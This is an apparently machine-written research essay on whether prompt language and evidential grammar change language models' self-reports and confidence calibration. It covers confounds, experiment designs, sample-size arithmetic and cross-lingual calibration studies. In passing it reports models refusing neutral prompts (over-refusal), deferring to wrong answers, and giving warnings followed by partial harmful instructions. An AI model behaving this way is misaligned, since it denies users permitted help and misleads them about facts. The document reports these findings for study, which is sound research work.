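Suppose a model that passes the screening test denies having feelings in 90 percent of its English answers but only 60 percent of its Turkish ones. Turkish grammar might be the reason, but the two languages also differ in their training text, politeness norms and safety training. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) points out that natural languages differ in so many respects that it is hard to isolate one property by comparing them.

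### What else changes with the language

Refusal training is probably the biggest problem for self-reports. Claude's refusals to write down a dream occurred only in English. Similarly, in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. Developers also train models to deny being conscious, and *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured this denial in 115 models. If this training is weaker in Turkish, a model will claim more feelings in Turkish regardless of the language's suffixes.

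English prompts don't always get the most refusals. *HealMed* (2026) found very few refusals on medical questions in nine languages, and GPT-4o refused most often in Zulu (2 percent) and Swahili (1.5 percent). In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a supreme-court context made the Swiss model Apertus refuse more requests, but the effect was much weaker in German than in French. Neither German nor French has obligatory evidentials, so languages can differ in this way without them.

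Politeness conventions also vary between languages, so a model that sounds unsure of itself in Japanese may only be polite. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59 percent of GPT-4o's epistemic markers in Japanese were weakeners such as "I think". Strengtheners such as "definitely" made up 42 percent in English, 53 percent in German and 80 percent in Mandarin. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found Japanese and German answers more formal and polite than English ones.

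Some differences between languages have an obvious cultural source. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores in several languages with their English scores. Arabic scores differed most on questions about God's love, where they were higher by 20.2 percent of the maximum score. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese prompts generally produced more stigmatizing answers about mental illness than English ones. Neither Mandarin nor English has obligatory evidentials, so they can't explain that difference.

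Translators can change a question without noticing. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a math problem in which "every second glass" is cheaper. The professional-looking German version has *jedes weitere Glas*, "each additional glass", which changes the answer. Questions about inner states are easier to mistranslate, because nobody can check the answer. A translator might render "conscious" as Turkish *bilinçli*, which can also mean "deliberate" or "well informed".

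The amount and quality of training text also vary between languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Tokenization differs too, as with the Japanese adjectives that Llama 3's tokenizer splits into bytes. Answer length also depends on the prompt language. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), five models wrote English answers that averaged 428 words after an English prompt and 268 after a Norwegian one. A longer answer has more room for both hedges and claims of feeling.

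Results can also differ between languages because the questions differ. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude deferred to wrong answers credited to a source 3.8 percent of the time in English and 24.0 percent of the time in Tamil. But the questions were not parallel, and the Indian-language ones were harder. When the prompt included no such answer, models got 48 percent of the Indian-language questions right, compared with 62 percent of the English ones. The paper rightly makes no causal claim about language.

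### What studies of prompt language support

A match between a grammatical feature and a model's behavior doesn't show that the grammar caused the behavior. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more willing to wait for a larger reward in languages that mark the future weakly, such as German and Mandarin. Some researchers have found the same correlation in people. But the speakers of these languages also have different economies and have written different things about money, and these differences could explain the models' behavior.

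*Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a better design because it varies the order of the sentence as well as the language. Its dataset, BICAUSE, contains 400 causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions. A forward chain reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", while a reversed one starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster. The model has to name the final result. The last column of the table shows how many more points a model lost in Chinese than in English when the order was reversed.

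| Model | English, forward | English, reversed | Chinese, forward | Chinese, reversed | Extra loss in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% | −0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.0% | −4.5 |
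| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% | −2.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn each language's habits of expression and apply them rigidly, especially in Chinese. The smallest Qwen model's results fit this conclusion well, but the four larger ones all did better on the reversed Chinese chains than on the forward ones. The results from two small Llama models were too erratic to count as evidence either way, and one model's score rose from 27 to 64 percent when the English order was reversed.

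Even the small model's result is weak evidence about grammar. Chinese grammar allows the reversed order, and the researchers think the model has seen few examples because Chinese writers rarely use it. The reversed English sentences, with phrases like "due to bread toasts", are ungrammatical. BICAUSE is more useful as a template, because a general weakness in Chinese would lower both Chinese scores and cancel out in the last column.

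Averaging across models can also hide opposite effects of a language. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* tested the American model GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 in English and Chinese on eight tasks, with 100 runs per combination. In one task, the model chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asian participants tend to pair the seagull with the sky, and higher scores mean more pairings like this. The average scores across the two models were nearly equal, at 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. But ERNIE 4.5 scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), while the published averages imply that GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30). If Chinese grammar encouraged such pairings, both models should have scored higher in Chinese.

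The task closest to a self-report asked each model to imagine being a person and rate how often it would like to have various feelings. English prompts raised the ratings for both excited and calm feelings. ERNIE gave the calm feelings the maximum score in all 100 English runs, so neither grammar nor anything else could raise it further. The 100 runs also repeat the same prompts, so significance tests that treat them as independent can't show whether the results would hold for other questions.

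Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, come closer to separating culture from language. They gave eight models 600 requests for personal advice in 12 languages besides English. In one condition, the model received and answered the question in, say, Turkish. In the other, it worked in English and was told to answer as a native Turkish speaker. In both, the model chose whether to confront the other person, withdraw or take a less direct approach.

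The models recommended confrontation in 34.1 percent of ordinary English cases, 32.3 percent with the persona and 28.8 percent in the other languages. The persona reproduced about a third of the 5.3-point drop without any foreign grammar. The remaining 3.5 points could come from grammar, but also from the training text or the translated questions. Bad translation is an unlikely explanation, because when Won and Hu repeated the analysis with only the closest translations, the models still recommended confrontation more often with the persona than in the other language, for all 12 languages. But a persona conveys a model's stereotype of, for example, Turkish speakers, which may be a poor substitute for what the model learned from Turkish text.

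The best case for a linguistic cause comes from judgments about knowing how to do something. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from two stories that Mizumoto had given to English and Japanese speakers. In one, a person who has never skied learns about it from books and videos. In the other, a person becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without training. The question is whether the first person knows how to ski and the second knows how to sing. The table gives the share or number of "yes" answers.

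| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Karaoke, English | Karaoke, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 26 of 100 | 0 of 20 |

The human differences run in opposite directions, so a general tendency to say "yes" in one language can't explain them. One possible reason, from a linguistic analysis that Mizumoto and colleagues cite, is that the Japanese construction concerns how one ought to do something while the English one concerns ability, although translators treat the two as equivalent.

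Microsoft's Copilot matched the speakers on both stories, but ChatGPT-4o didn't match the "yes" answers in either language, although both products ran on GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the difference to the companies' later training, though the products' hidden instructions could also contribute. Copilot didn't match Japanese speakers on a similar story about swimming, where it said "no" all five times. Language alone can't be the cause, because results differed even with the same language and the same underlying model.

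The ski story closely resembles a chatbot's situation. A model has been trained on a lot of text about skiing but has never skied. If a user asks whether it knows how to ski, "no" may be right in English and "yes" in Japanese, even though the model's state is the same. Before comparing self-reports in two languages, researchers should ask native speakers what would make each answer true.

Even where speakers of two languages clearly differ, models need not follow them. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) had 320 people and five models interpret "this" and "that" across a table. When the speaker was "you", 81.5 percent of English speakers' answers took "that plate" to be the far one, compared with 52 percent of Chinese speakers' answers. The researchers conclude that the models treated both languages in an English way, but their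 figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the language did change its answers, though not in the way it changes people's. When the other person had asked for "this plate" to be eaten, the model's most common answer in Chinese was that only that plate remained. It almost never gave that answer in English, and hardly any Chinese speakers gave it.

The closest attempt to isolate a grammatical feature is *Beyond Content* (2025), which studied image generation. It compared prompts containing grammatically masculine or feminine words with prompts in English and Chinese, which don't mark gender on nouns. Compared with English prompts, masculine forms raised the share of men in the pictures by 51.0 points. Feminine forms had a much less consistent effect, which averaged 3.0 points. The effect persisted in comparisons of words with similar meanings, so grammar can influence what a model produces.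 But gender often gives direct information about the person to be drawn, whereas *-mIş* doesn't indicate whether a model has feelings.

### Changing one thing at a time

A stronger design starts within one language and uses the fact that Turkish requires an evidential only in the past tense. After a chatbot has quoted a fee, the researcher asks *Bu rakamın kaynağı ne?*, "What is the source of this figure?", which contains no evidential for the model to copy. The researcher instructs the model to answer in either the past tense, as in *aldım* or *almışım* ("I took it"), or the present, as in *Sözleşmede yazıyor*, "It's written in the contract". The researcher then uses a separate multiple-choice question to check whether the model can identify the source. In half the trials the fee is in the contract, and in the other half the model had to work it out. If the grammar helps, accuracy should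 be higher with the past tense for both kinds of fee. If *-mIş* merely makes the model more cautious, it will say "I worked it out" more often for both.

Tense could matter in its own right, so the researcher runs the same comparison in English. The quantity of interest is

(Turkish past − Turkish present) − (English past − English present).

General differences between the languages cancel out if they affect both tenses equally. The Hindi and Russian construction pairs allow a similar comparison for experiencers without a change of tense.

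The second step is to compare languages that hedge about equally but differ in evidentials. Bulgarian and Serbian are a more promising pair than Japanese and English. They are related neighbors, but Bulgarian has verb forms for events the speaker did not witness, and standard Serbian has no matching set. Japanese and English are a poor choice because Japanese has both more hedging and special rules for reporting feelings. The researcher should check that the model hedges about equally in both languages by counting weakeners and strengtheners in its answers to factual questions. Refusal rates and answer lengths should match too. If no pair comes close, it is better to drop this step than to correct for large differences afterwards.

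The third step adds the markers to English, so that the language stays the same. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* describes two general ways to make an artificial language: modify real text, or generate sentences from an invented grammar. Modified text is more realistic but keeps the original's quirks, while generated text is easier to control. Adding the markers is a small change of the first kind. The model could end each statement with *vel* for something it read in the conversation, *sor* for something it worked out and *nim* for something it already knew.

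*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) used a similar method to teach markers. Models saw sentences from an artificial language in which invented nouns took markers such as *ka* and *po*, and then had to fill in the blanks. Teaching *vel* and *sor* through examples avoids telling the model to think about its sources.

A researcher can borrow a real marker, such as Turkish *-mış*, and attach it to English verbs without explaining it. The model can then use what it learned from Turkish text, so any benefit would suggest that experience with real evidentials matters. However, *-mış* may also bring in Turkish topics or make the model switch language. An invented marker avoids this, but it can only test whether having to choose a source helps.

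The last step is a placebo in which the model gets the same three markers in the same position, but *vel* now goes with statements about people, *sor* with statements about things and *nim* with statements about amounts. The prompt is equally long and strange, and every statement still requires a choice of marker, but that choice doesn't depend on the source of the information.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows why this separation matters. Adding a list of relevant French and English word pairs to test questions raised a small model's scores by 2.33 points, but adding unrelated pairs raised them by 2.60, so the gain was not evidence that the model was using the vocabulary. An earlier estimate of 5 to 9 points was larger because the language of the answer template had also changed.

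Other researchers have used similar controls. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) compares explaining the relevant grammatical rule with explaining an irrelevant one. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses a placebo with the same layout as the real prompt but no useful content. The pilot version of this placebo accidentally damaged the task, which would have made the real prompt look better than it was. A placebo marker should therefore leave the model's accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged.

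### Which results would favor which explanation

The comparisons are informative only in combination.

| Comparison | If grammar matters | If culture matters | If the model only follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish tense effect minus English tense effect | Change | No change | No change |
| Turkish and English answers in the present tense | No difference | Difference | No difference |
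| Bulgarian and Serbian, well matched | Difference | Little difference | No difference |
| English with source markers and with placebo markers | Source markers do better | No difference | No difference |
| English with placebo markers and without markers | No difference | No difference | Change |

Real results will probably be mixed. If source markers raise accuracy from 60 to 72 percent and placebo markers raise it to 69, then at most 3 of the 12 points come from the meaning of the markers. If *vel* and *sor* beat the placebo but the Turkish contrast shows no effect, the benefit comes from having to name a source, and plain English words might work just as well. A Turkish effect without an effect from the invented markers would suggest that a model needs long exposure to evidentials in its training text.

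Instruction-following is an especially plausible confound when models report inner states. In the English-language experiments of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported experiences in 66 percent of trials when its prompt told it to attend to its own processing, and in none under three control prompts. A Turkish prompt that focuses on what the model "felt" or "witnessed" could produce a similar increase even if the grammar had no effect.

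### How many answers an experiment needs

Suppose a model affirms a state such as unease in 30 percent of its answers, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 40 percent. The usual choices are a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect of that size. With *p*₁ = 0.30, *p*₂ = 0.40 and *p* = 0.35 for their average, the number of independent answers needed in each arm is

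*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 356.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation. The difficulty is the word "independent". If a researcher asks one question ten times, the answers will resemble one another, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to allow for this when computing standard errors. For planning, *GYROval* (2026) gives the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the number of answers needed:

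1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is their correlation. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The researcher needs 356 × 5.5 = 1,958 answers, or about 196 questions asked ten times each.

| Answers per question | Questions per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 3 | 238 | 714 |
| 10 | 196 | 1,960 |

Collecting ten answers per question instead of three reduces the number of questions needed by only 42 and nearly triples the total number of answers. At least 178 questions are needed however many answers each one gets, so it is usually better to write more questions than to collect more answers to each.

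Using the same questions in both arms makes the comparison considerably more precise, because an unusually provocative question then affects both. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard errors for such paired comparisons. If a question's tendency to elicit a "yes" correlates at 0.8 between the arms, about 54 questions with ten answers each would be enough in this example. A pilot is needed to estimate that correlation.

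The Turkish-English tense comparison needs a larger sample because it subtracts one difference from another. Without pairing, detecting a 10-point result takes about 392 questions in each of the four groups, with ten answers per question.

A pilot also has to check the 30 percent starting rate. The models that Kaiser and Enderby questioned consistently denied being sentient, and a model trained to give one answer may give it with every suffix. Answers to milder questions, about unease or preference, may change more easily.

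Collecting more answers doesn't make up for testing few languages. Comparing one evidential language with one that lacks evidentials gives a sample of one language of each type. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for statistics of this kind, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent gives false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time. An experiment on Turkish can support a conclusion about Turkish, but not about evidential languages in general.

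### Common failures and their signs

A model may answer in the wrong language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) detects this with the line-level pass rate, the share of answers in which every line is in the intended language. A score near zero in every language but one is a warning sign. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), a Qwen2 model gave most of its answers in Chinese, which made it seem to have lost its knowledge in most languages. Leading models are more reliable. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found stray Latin letters in 0.35 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 5.07 percent of those from a large Qwen3 model. Short answers need their own category because some, such as "80%", belong to no particular language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) varies the three languages separately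 and labels such answers "indeterminate".

Translated disclaimers can look like self-reports. *Who Put the I in AI?* treats "As an AI language model, I don't have ..." as a fixed formula whose completion reveals nothing about what the model believes. A model may translate the formula word for word into Turkish, where a scorer who searches for English keywords will miss it. Signs of a translated formula include near-identical sentences in answers to unrelated questions and a disclaimer that the rest of the answer contradicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models answering in Malay, Telugu and several other languages sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. When its human and model raters disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal, the human label counted, and the same policy makes sense for denials of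 feeling.

Model judges often favor English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) showed four judges the same pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of their preferences flipped when the language changed, and all four were most accurate in English. A small average bias can hide large biases in individual languages. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), one method had an overall language bias of just 0.009 because large positive and negative biases nearly canceled out.

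One check is to translate answers and score them again. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* did this with Hindi and found that answers first written in English still scored better after translation into Hindi, so the original Hindi answers were worse. Translation can erase the grammar under study, so this check suits only answers where an evidential makes no difference.

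## Measuring confidence across languages

Confidence is the easiest kind of self-report to check, so a test of whether evidential grammar improves self-reports could start with whether a model's "80 percent" is more reliable in Turkish than in English. Several large studies have compared confidence across languages, and a few include languages with evidentials. None varied the grammar, but they give an idea of how large its effect would have to be to stand out from the other differences between languages.

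### Calibration, discrimination and P(True)

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

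Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90 percent sure of 60 of them and gets 45 right, or 75 percent. It is 60 percent sure of the other 40 and gets 20 right, or 50 percent. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13,

or 13 percent.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 65 correct and 35 wrong answers in the example form 2,275 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 45 × 20 = 900 of them, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075, so the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275 = 0.63.

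Either measure can change without the other. If the model said 75 percent instead of 90 and 50 percent instead of 60, the ECE would fall to zero and the AUROC would stay at 0.63. If it said "65 percent" every time, the ECE would also be zero, since 65 of the 100 answers are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and a user couldn't tell which answers to check. A language that makes a model sound more modest could easily improve the ECE without improving the AUROC.

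Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can ask the model for a percentage, or take the probability it gives to the option it picks in a multiple-choice question. They can also use P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. In this method, they show the model a question and the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability that the model's next word is "True".

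### Changing only the language of the check

P(True) involves the language of the question, the language of the answer and the verifier language, which is the language of the instruction to judge the answer. Most studies change all three at once. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, from October 2026, varies them independently in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three sets in all 36 combinations of question and answer language. Each model then judged each of its answers once in each of the six verifier languages. Because the answer stays the same across these judgments, any change in confidence can't be due to a change in accuracy.

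One answer shows how far confidence can move. A model answered an English question about the date of the Great Fire of London correctly, in French, and then judged the answer:

| Verifier language | P(True) |
|---|---|
| English | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.0001 |
| Hindi | 0.00000003 |

This is an extreme case, with the widest range among 109 comparable human-reviewed answers. On average, the verifier language changed the ECE by up to 4 points and the AUROC by at most 0.02. The ECE was already poor, at 27 to 37 percent depending on the question set. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three sets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest.

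Discrimination improved when a model answered in the language of the question or of the verifier instruction, with AUROC rising by about 0.02 to 0.03 on the two sets with free-text answers. Neither match reliably improved calibration. A researcher who tests Turkish questions with an English instruction may therefore underestimate how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Of the six languages, the most relevant are Korean, which has evidential endings; Japanese, which restricts how people report others' feelings; and Hindi, which has dative experiencers. The models did worst on Korean topics. They answered only 33 percent of questions about Korean history, geography, culture and celebrities correctly, and their ECE on these was 6 to 12 points above the average for the other countries' topics. But this happened even when both the question and the answer were in other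 languages, so the models' limited knowledge of Korea is a better explanation than Korean grammar. Asking and answering in Korean raised accuracy on the Korean topics by 17 points, after adjusting for how well the models do in each language generally. The corresponding gain was 19 points for Hindi and about 10 for Japanese.

Accuracy on exam questions was 20 points lower in Hindi than in English. Some of that gap comes from translation errors, since reviewers found major defects, such as fractions turned into dates, in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi questions they checked. When the verifier instructions were in Hindi or Japanese, calibration error fell between the level for French and the levels for Korean and Chinese.

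These results are not evidence for or against an effect of grammar. The models always gave their verdict with the English words "True" and "False", because tokenizers split the equivalents in Japanese, Korean and Hindi into pieces, so no model had to write a Korean verb ending to report its confidence. Many of the answers also had no verb, since the instructions for one set asked for one to three words. Calibration errors were as high in Chinese, which has no evidential endings, as in Korean.

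A change of format mattered more than any change of language. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers measured P(True) again with a prompt template that switches on the model's "thinking" mode, although it still wrote no reasoning. The ECE on one question set improved from 24 to 14 percent, but the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.57. The median P(True) dropped from 1.00 to 0.52, so the model had become less confident about nearly everything, and its confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A prompt that makes a model hedge could have the same effect, and a researcher who looked only at the ECE would mistake it for an improvement.

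The same design could isolate an evidential if the researcher kept all three languages Turkish. After each answer, the model would judge one of two statements:

- *Soruyu doğru yanıtla-dı-m* (question correctly answer-PAST-I), "I answered the question correctly"
- *Soruyu doğru yanıtla-mış-ım* (question correctly answer-INDIRECT-I), "It seems I answered the question correctly"

A third statement with a different verb but the same suffix, such as *cevapla-dı-m*, would show how much confidence shifts after any small rewording. Changing the suffix would have to shift confidence more than that, and it would have to raise the AUROC as well as lower the ECE. This would test only how the model reads an evidential, so a separate trial should have it write one.

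### Looking for evidential languages among a hundred others

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared eight model families in more than 100 languages. On translated exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6 percent in English and an average of 23.1 percent across 14 other languages. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test that covers the full range of languages, its ECE was 4.0 percent in English and 10.9 percent on average.

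The gap also depends on the model. For Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, it was only 1.6 points on the exam questions, and Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated outside English. Llama 3 was usually underconfident in other languages, with average confidence of 34.5 percent and accuracy of 41.2 percent. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in nearly all of them.

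A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally take its confidence from the last one. To explain the gap, Zhou and colleagues instead calculated the probability of the model's final answer at every layer. In English, calibration improved through the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a little earlier, from about the 24th of Llama 3's 32 layers, and then got worse. They suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and that the last layers fit English best because the models were trained mostly on English. Averaging the better layers for each language cut Llama 3's ECE from 22.4 to 6.0 percent without retraining.

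This supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it, since they didn't train a model with less English to see whether the gap shrinks. Some of the gap may also come from formatting. Llama 3's average confidence in Japanese was 24.0 percent. If the four options shared all the probability, the most likely one would always have at least 25 percent, so the model must have put some of the probability on other tokens, perhaps a space or a different kind of letter. When the researchers scored a smaller sample in two other ways, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 18.5 points to 6.9 with one method and 5.5 with the other.

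The same model can give the same answer in the same language and look well or badly calibrated depending on where in the model researchers measure its confidence. When comparing Turkish with English, they therefore need to rule out the last few layers as the source of any difference in calibration before attributing the difference to a Turkish evidential suffix.

The Belebele results can show whether evidential languages stand out. The first twelve languages in this table have evidentials or, for Japanese, related rules. Llama 3 answered 400 questions in each.

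| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 71.8% | 4.2% | 0.78 |
| Guarani | 39.8% | 6.6% | 0.66 |
| Tibetan | 29.0% | 6.8% | 0.60 |
| Macedonian | 77.8% | 7.8% | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 78.2% | 8.5% | 0.79 |
| Uzbek | 69.0% | 13.4% | 0.77 |
| Bulgarian | 80.8% | 13.6% | 0.78 |
| Azerbaijani | 66.8% | 14.3% | 0.72 |
| Korean | 77.8% | 14.5% | 0.78 |
| Kazakh | 63.5% | 19.3% | 0.76 |
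| Kyrgyz | 63.0% | 21.9% | 0.74 |
| Japanese | 66.5% | 29.9% | 0.73 |
| Average of all languages | 57.6% | 10.9% | 0.69 |

They don't stand out. Five of the twelve have a lower ECE than average and seven a higher one. Turkish, Uzbek, Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Kyrgyz are related and all have indirect evidentials, yet their errors range from 8.5 to 21.9 percent. Tibetan's low error is no achievement, because the model was close to guessing and its confidence was suitably low. (Georgian and Armenian are missing because the model got almost nothing right in them, far less than by guessing, so their calibration figures mean nothing.)

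Comparing closely related languages is fairer than comparing each language with the average. Bulgarian has evidential verb forms and Serbian doesn't, but their calibration errors are similar, at 13.6 and 13.0 percent. Estonian has a reportative form that Finnish lacks, and their errors are 4.2 and 6.0 percent. With 400 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of a few percent by chance, so chance could explain both differences. Croatian has nearly the same grammar as Serbian, but its error is 8.2 percent, so the two differ more than Serbian and Bulgarian do.

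Japanese has the highest error of the twelve, but the two written forms of Chinese have similar errors, at 24.4 and 30.6 percent, and Chinese has no evidential endings. The ranking also changes with the model. On the exam questions, the ECE for Japanese was 28.4 percent in Llama 3, 16.3 percent in Aya and 6.7 percent in Qwen2.5. For English it was 4.6, 20.7 and 15.8 percent, so Aya and Qwen2.5 were better calibrated in Japanese than in English. If Japanese grammar affected calibration, it would probably push different models in the same direction.

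These results rule out the simple idea that a model which has learned an evidential language will be better calibrated whenever it works in that language. Evidentials could still have an effect when the model uses them, since its answers in these tests were single letters.

Surprisingly, P(True) was nearly as well calibrated in other languages as in English. On math problems, Llama 3's stated confidence had an ECE of 12.8 percent in English and 23.8 percent in seven other languages, but for P(True) the figures were 11.0 and 12.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues discount this because their P(True) instruction was always in English, and they think the model was responding to the instruction more than to the answer. That seems wrong given their own results. Average confidence can never differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. The model solved 65.6 percent of the English problems, with a P(True)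 ECE of 11.0 percent, and 14.0 percent of the Bengali ones, with an ECE of 12.2 percent. Its average P(True) must therefore have been at least 54.6 percent in English and at most 26.2 percent in Bengali. Even with an English instruction, the model was evidently much less confident in Bengali, where it was much less accurate.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies are small, and most are a year or more old. Newer and larger models are more accurate in every language, but their confidence still doesn't adjust enough when the language changes.

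Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of text. Applications use these probabilities directly, for example to block a request or pass it to a person. Every model was less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English, by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8 points. For each model, the researchers set a confidence threshold above which 95 percent of its English answers were correct. Above the same threshold, 93.6 percent of answers were correct in German, 91.3 percent in Hindi and 90.0 percent in Tamil.

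Languages with many dative experiencers show no common pattern. Relative to English, overconfidence grew by 0.8 points in German, 1.3 in Russian, 2.0 in Hindi and 2.7 in Tamil. It also grew by 2.7 points in Thai, which has no case endings, and by 3.5 in Swahili. The underlying model made a bigger difference. On the same Tamil sentences, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0.

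How a test is translated also affects the results. Du and colleagues gave models human and machine translations of the same questions, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On Belebele, accuracy rose from 94.1 percent with the human translation to 97.7 percent with the machine translation. A researcher who uses a language model to translate a test into Turkish will probably find a smaller gap between English and Turkish than Turkish users experience.

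Temperature scaling is also a simple way to improve calibration, and it doesn't depend on grammar. It adjusts all of a model's confidence values with a single number, which a researcher fits to questions with known answers. With 500 such questions per language, it lowered the ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 percent. It can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, but a prompt built on evidentials would need to improve calibration more than temperature scaling does to justify the extra effort.

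Applications that ignore these differences can treat languages unequally. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which a larger model handles the questions a small model is least confident about. When they ranked questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu together, the share that went to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points.

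Commercial chatbots more often have to state their confidence as a number. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to be right, once before answering and once after. On English trivia, the expected calibration error after answering was 19 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Claude. Calibration stayed much the same when the questions and prompts were in Marathi, a relative of Hindi that also has dative experiencers. It was considerably worse on 201 questions that Marathi speakers had written about local events. Both sets of questions were in Marathi, so the likely reason is that the models knew less about those events.

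*MSQA* (2026) uses questions that originate in each language, and even the best-calibrated model, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, had an expected calibration error of 34.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model overall, had an error of 39.1 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 58.9 percent. For most models, answers with a stated confidence above 90 percent were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time. A test that translates English trivia questions into other languages will miss most of this miscalibration.

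A model may have better information about its errors than it reports, and some of that information doesn't depend on the language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a simple classifier on two small models' activations while they answered questions in French, to predict which answers were correct. On one set of questions, the classifier for Qwen3 8B reached an AUROC of 0.82 in French and, without further training, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. It relied mostly on the middle layers. If a signal like this exists before the model has chosen its words, evidential grammar would only have to help the model express more of it in the answer.

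### Confidence in words

Users decide whether to check a model's answer based on phrases like "I think" or "definitely", since they rarely see an expected calibration error (ECE) or ask for a percentage. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou study both which of these epistemic markers models use and how people respond to them.

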